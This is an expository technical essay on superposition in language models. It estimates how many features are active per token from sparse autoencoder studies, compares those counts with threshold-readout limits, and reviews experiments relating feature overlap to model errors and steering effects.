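The difference between likely features and controls is small but consistent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found a mean exponent above 2 for matched prompts in five other models, and again when they changed the layer, the type of text or the measure of change.

The true effect could be larger if the estimated directions are inaccurate. In the toy network with known features, q was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8. That network is too different from a language model to be used to estimate how large the effect should be in a language model. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high exponent also found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so the exponent alone cannot identify features.

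An exponent above 2 suggests that the model treats certain directions specially, but it doesn't show that the model learned to do so because of interference. A network with a separate dimension for every feature could produce a similar exponent if it used thresholds to compute with those features, as in the "social security" example. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the amount of interference during training, for instance by training otherwise similar models with different widths, and check whether the thresholds change with it.

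## How many features are active in language models, and what errors follow

Whether a filter works depends largely on k, the number of features active at once. Researchers can't count a language model's active features directly, so they estimate k by counting the learned directions that a sparse autoencoder uses to reconstruct each activation vector.

### Counts from sparse autoencoders

The best-known early counts come from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. In all three, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token. For the largest autoencoder, that is fewer than one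 direction in 100,000.

Over a sample of 10 million tokens, roughly 2% of the directions in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were never active. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million directions that were active at least once.

Anthropic has not published the model's width, so we cannot calculate the feature density k/d. In theory, a layer with random feature directions would need about 25,000 dimensions for one threshold to separate 300 equally strong active features from 12 million or more inactive ones.

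Many newer autoencoders use a Top-K rule, which keeps the k highest readings on each token and sets the rest to zero. The trainer chooses k in advance. Borobia and colleagues list autoencoders for the language model Pythia-160m, from the research group EleutherAI, that keep 64 directions per token. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) kept 256 of 2,048 directions in a one-layer language model of width 512 and explained 90% of the variance.

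### Comparing the counts with the limit

We know k, n and d for these settings, so we can compare them with the earlier limit of order d/ln n. We assume that the dictionary is the model's true list of features and that k is the true number active. We also assume random directions, independent features that all have strength 1 when active, and a single threshold that must classify every feature correctly. The table includes the smallest and largest dictionaries for Pythia-160m, which has a width of 768.

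| | One-layer model | Pythia-160m, small dictionary | Pythia-160m, large dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features, k | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Features, n | 2,048 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Width, d | 512 | 768 | 768 |
| Density, k/d | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Limit on k, threshold of 0.5 | about 8 | about 12 | about 9 |
| Limit on k, best threshold | about 13 | about 18 | about 15 |
| False positives at the best threshold | 33 | 7 | 6 |
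| Misses at the best threshold | 192 | 19 | 39 |

The published counts of active features are about 4 to 20 times higher than the limit. If the assumptions held, a single threshold would miss most of the active features in two of the three cases. In the one-layer model, it would make about 225 errors per token, only slightly fewer than the 256 errors that would result from reporting every feature as inactive.

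The one-layer model is a poor test of the theory, however, because its autoencoder barely uses most of its dictionary. Baker and Li found that 75% of the directions were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if all were used equally. Those directions can supply at most about 19 of the 256 active on an average token, so the remaining 504 or so must each be active on nearly half of all tokens, on average. A 512-dimensional space has room for 504 perpendicular directions, so this code need not involve much superposition among the frequently active directions.

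Pythia-160m is a more useful case, and the assumption of equal strengths matters most there. Suppose 10 of the 64 active features have strength 1 and the other 54 have strength 0.2. The interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths, which would be about 12 instead of 64. In the large dictionary, a threshold of 0.6 would detect nearly all of the 10 strong features and produce a false positive on only about one token in 16. The weak features could not be distinguished from inactive ones, because about 3,700 inactive features would have readings above 0.2.

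A layer can therefore exceed the limit on k and still filter its strongest features well. The limit also assumes that the next layer reads all n features. A neuron that reads only a few of them has far fewer chances to pick up a false positive, although each reading is just as noisy.

### The autoencoder as a filter

A standard sparse autoencoder computes each feature's activity as

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ),

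where eᵢ is a direction learned for reading the feature. This is a readout followed by a bias and a threshold, as in the toy model, so the autoencoder can make the same errors as the filter that researchers want to study. It can miss a weak feature or report an absent one, and either error changes the count.

Training also affects where the threshold falls. Templeton and colleagues penalized the total activity of all features, which pushes weak activity to zero. They chose the strength of this penalty partly because it tended to produce interpretable features. A weaker penalty would normally let more features through, so the count of fewer than 300 active features depends on both the model and the training settings.

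A Top-K autoencoder keeps the same number of features for every token, however many the model is using. It therefore can't show how k varies between tokens, even though the inputs with the most active features should cause most of the errors. The cut-off may not fall at a natural boundary either. In one autoencoder that keeps 256 features per token, Baker and Li measured the gap between the smallest reading kept and the largest one dropped. The median gap was 0.0001, and the gap was at most 0.0006 on 99% of tokens. If exactly 256 features had been active and the rest had produced only weak interference, we would expect a larger gap.

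The choice of k can also affect which features the autoencoder learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this on synthetic data with a known average number of active features, and found that a wrong k led the autoencoder to learn wrong features. The true features tended to occur together in certain combinations, but they were at right angles to each other, so an autoencoder can learn the wrong directions even when there is no interference to filter.

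### What the autoencoder leaves out

The autoencoder's reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Some of this remainder could come from features too weak or too rare for the autoencoder to learn. A feature's contribution to the variance is proportional to the square of its strength, so the remainder could include a large number of weak features. If 300 features explained 65% of the variance, about 4,000 more at one-fifth of their typical strength could account for the rest.

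The true k could therefore be more than ten times the published count, but interference with the stronger features would grow much less. If feature directions are random, the typical interference depends on the length of the activation vector, not on k, so including the 35% of the variance that the reconstruction misses raises the estimate by at most 24%. The uncertainty about k matters mainly for whether the network can read its weak features.

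In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well an autoencoder's error (the activation vector minus its reconstruction) can be predicted from the activation vector. A linear map predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. We would expect this if the autoencoder had failed to learn some features that a linear readout can detect. But the error would also be predictable if the autoencoder made all its outputs slightly too weak, because it would then resemble a smaller copy of the activation vector.

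*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-9B with others trained only on clinical text. The specialised autoencoders left smaller errors, and a linear map could predict less of that error. This is some evidence that the general-purpose autoencoders had missed clinical features that an autoencoder could have represented.

The nonlinear error, which is the part a linear map cannot predict, seems to differ from the rest. Engels and colleagues found fewer unlearned features in it, and autoencoders trained on it performed worse. Replacing the one-step encoder with an iterative search through the same dictionary reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so a poor threshold in the encoder does not explain most of it. Nonlinear structure in the activations could explain it. If so, counting active directions would not fully describe the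 load on the network.

### A test with known features

Synthetic data can show how far an autoencoder's count of active features may be from the true number. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, placed 256 features in 64 dimensions with fixed random directions. Each feature was active on at most one input in 32, at a strength between 1 and 2. An average input therefore had 8 active features, or fewer in settings where some features could occur only together with another. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders with the standard ReLU encoder and activity penalty, across ten combinations of settings.

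None of the 200 recovered the full dictionary. Full recovery required each true feature to have its own learned direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. Only 0.42% of the individual features had a match this close. Yet the reconstructions were almost perfect, with a squared error of roughly 0.1% or less of the data's squared length.

The learned codes were also 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, with between 75 and 123 directions active on an average input, compared with 4 to 8 true features. The active directions outnumbered the space's 64 dimensions, which helps explain how the autoencoders could reconstruct the data without finding its features. Any 64 independent directions are enough to build every vector in a 64-dimensional space if their strengths can be positive or negative. Having many more directions to choose from makes this possible with positive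 strengths alone.

Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 autoencoders, trained the more common way, on a small batch of data at each step, also failed to recover the dictionary. A third of these had only 128 directions, so they could not have recovered all 256 features.

Counts from language models may not be 10 to 28 times too high, as they were in these results. Plascencia counted any activity above 0.00000001, so some of the extra directions may have contributed almost nothing. The penalties were tiny compared with the features' strengths, and the autoencoders reconstructed the data far more accurately than those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. A stronger penalty might produce sparser codes, although the two strongest penalties tested gave the densest ones. Plascencia did not test Top-K autoencoders, in which the trainer sets the count directly.

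The data also had too many active features for a one-step encoder to read accurately. With 256 features in 64 dimensions, the rule of thumb allows only about three even at the best threshold, so an encoder that read along the true directions would still make many errors with eight active. Plascencia describes the result as a gap between what sparse coding can recover in principle and what this kind of training achieves. The gap matters for language models because the published values of k in the table above also exceed the one-threshold limit.

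### Directions in published dictionaries

The estimates for Pythia-160m assume random directions, but the directions in the 40 published sets that Borobia and colleagues measured were less evenly spread than random ones. In those sets, a linear readout with a threshold was guaranteed to fail for some feature at 4 to 40 fewer active features than in random sets.

The unevenness comes from how much of the space each feature has to itself. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, all scaled to length 1. Borobia and colleagues calculate each feature's leverage,

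ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀ (WWᵀ)⁻¹ wᵢ.

The leverages of all n features add up to d, so their average is d/n. Now take the best linear readout for feature i, scaled so that it gives 1 when feature i alone is active at strength 1. The squares of its responses to all the other features add up to

1/ℓᵢ − 1.

With 16 features per dimension, the total is 15 for a feature of average leverage and 31 for a feature with half that leverage, so the same active features would typically cause about 44% more interference in the second. If every feature has the same leverage, the average crosstalk is as low as possible for that number of features and dimensions.

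Random directions come within 0.05% of this minimum, while the published sets exceeded it by 0.6% to 20%. These figures are for squared crosstalk, so even a 20% excess makes typical interference only about 10% larger. Calculations based on random directions should therefore be fairly accurate for the best linear readout when the active features are a random selection. They may be less accurate for readouts along the features' own directions, which can have more interference when the directions cluster together.

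Many autoencoders keep more than the 13 to 45 active features at which failure was guaranteed, but the guarantee is a worst-case result about one feature. Some mixture of activation vectors with the feature present equals a mixture of vectors with it absent, so no linear readout with a threshold can label all of them correctly. These vectors may never occur in real text. At the values of k that these autoencoders use, nearly every feature in the random sets also fails this test, so only the difference between the learned and random sets is informative.

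The earlier comparison with a randomly initialised model used the language model SmolLM2-135M. In the untrained copy, average crosstalk was only 0.4% to 0.65% above the minimum in all ten layers, and it was higher in every layer of the trained model.

The choice of layer mattered more than the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B, crosstalk was 20% above the minimum at layer 17 and 1.8% above it at the last layer. In Pythia-160m, it stayed about 7% above the minimum while the dictionary grew 16-fold. Directions that are never active can distort all of these figures because they still change the leverage of the others. This could be a serious problem for very large dictionaries, since two-thirds of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet was inactive.

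Borobia and colleagues did not test whether an earlier point of guaranteed failure makes a dictionary less useful or a model more likely to make mistakes. Answering the second question requires evidence about the model's behaviour.

### Errors on combinations of concepts

If interference causes mistakes, a model should have more trouble combining two concepts when their representations overlap. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using the measured overlap between separate concepts to predict errors on questions that combine them.

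In one experiment, Lu and colleagues used two-step factual questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. They kept only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately, in this case who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. They recorded the activation vector at the end of each part and calculated the cosine similarity between the two vectors, ignoring its sign. They ranked the two-step questions from highest similarity to lowest.

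Llama-3.2-3B got 78% of the combined questions wrong and made more errors on those with higher similarity. The correlation between similarity and a correct answer was −0.21, so similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether answers were correct. Lu and colleagues measured how well the ranking found errors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of errors among the questions checked so far, averaged over the ranking. This area was 0.873, compared with 0.784 for a random order. Two larger models gave similar results.

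| Model | Correlation with correct answers | Score of similarity ranking | Score of random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.21 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.146 | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.207 | 0.699 | 0.603 |

A second experiment tested facts in ten languages other than English. Lu and colleagues represented each fact by the activation vector for the English question, and each language by a set of directions that captured most of the variation in ordinary text. In Llama-3.2-3B, greater overlap between fact and language predicted more errors in all ten languages, with correlations from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch. In two other models, ranking facts by overlap predicted errors better than a random order in 19 of 20 model-language pairs, although the improvement for Japanese in Llama-2-7B was not statistically significant. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B,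 which Lu and colleagues suggest may store some facts directly in Chinese. Overlap with an English representation would then matter less.

The result for two-step questions depends on how the activation vectors are prepared. The vectors form large clusters by question type, and Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring similarity. Without this step, the correlation in Llama-3.2-3B was +0.18 instead of −0.21. They argue that differences between clusters hide the true relationship, since higher similarity did predict more errors within each pair of clusters. Their explanation is plausible, but the raw overlap between activation vectors still does not predict errors in the expected way.

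This similarity may also have causes other than interference. Each activation vector contains many features, so two vectors can be similar because their concepts share features, even if all of the model's feature directions are at right angles. Questions about closely related facts may be easy to confuse for that reason. Some of these questions may also be harder because the facts rarely appear together in the training data.

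Lu and colleagues checked the second explanation only in small networks trained on a synthetic task, translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In 11 of 13 settings, similarity predicted errors better than the frequency of the concepts or how often they occurred together. The researchers also trained 75 networks on identical data from different random starts. If the training data alone determined which commands were hard, one network's ranking should have predicted another network's errors as well as that network's own ranking did. Each network's own ranking was only slightly better, with an average position of 42 out of 75, where 75 is best and chance would give 38. Much of what similarity predicts may therefore come from the data the networks share.

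These experiments also do not measure how many features are active or whether any reading crosses a threshold. Their results are consistent with interference causing errors, but a model without superposition could produce the same pattern if related concepts were easier to confuse.

### Pushing one feature and measuring another

Interventions provide more direct evidence that overlapping directions affect each other. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 directions for two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They selected 180 target features in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2 Small. For each target, they looked for features with seemingly unrelated descriptions whose directions overlapped with the target's by varying amounts.

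Gong and colleagues then added one of these other directions to the model's activations and measured whether its next-token predictions moved towards words associated with the target. They did, and they moved further when the directions overlapped more. This relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the similarity between the features' descriptions. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M. Greater depth does not seem to explain the difference, because Gemma-2-2B is deeper than GPT-2 Small but showed a larger effect on the same measure.

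The geometry implies some effect of this kind. If two directions of length 1 overlap by 0.4, adding 10 units along one adds 4 units to the readout of the other. The experiment is evidence that later layers do not remove all of this change before it reaches the output. However, Gong and colleagues tuned the size of each push, up to 20 units in either direction, to get a strong effect without disrupting the model's output too much. A filter that removes ordinary interference could still let through changes this large.

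The overlaps were also unusually large. They ranged from near zero to above 0.4, while two random directions in Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512, typically overlap by about 0.04. In ordinary text, most interference should come from many small overlaps combined, but the experiment did not test natural combinations of active features.

The "unrelated" features may also have been related in ways that their short descriptions did not capture. Gong and colleagues asked two AI models to examine about 459,000 pairs with high overlap and dissimilar descriptions, and at least one model found a plausible link in 27.7% of them. In another test, an AI model had to choose the more closely related of two pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the pair with the higher overlap 64.3% of the time, versus 50% by chance. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect associations that the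 model being studied learned from text, in which case one feature's influence on the other could be useful.
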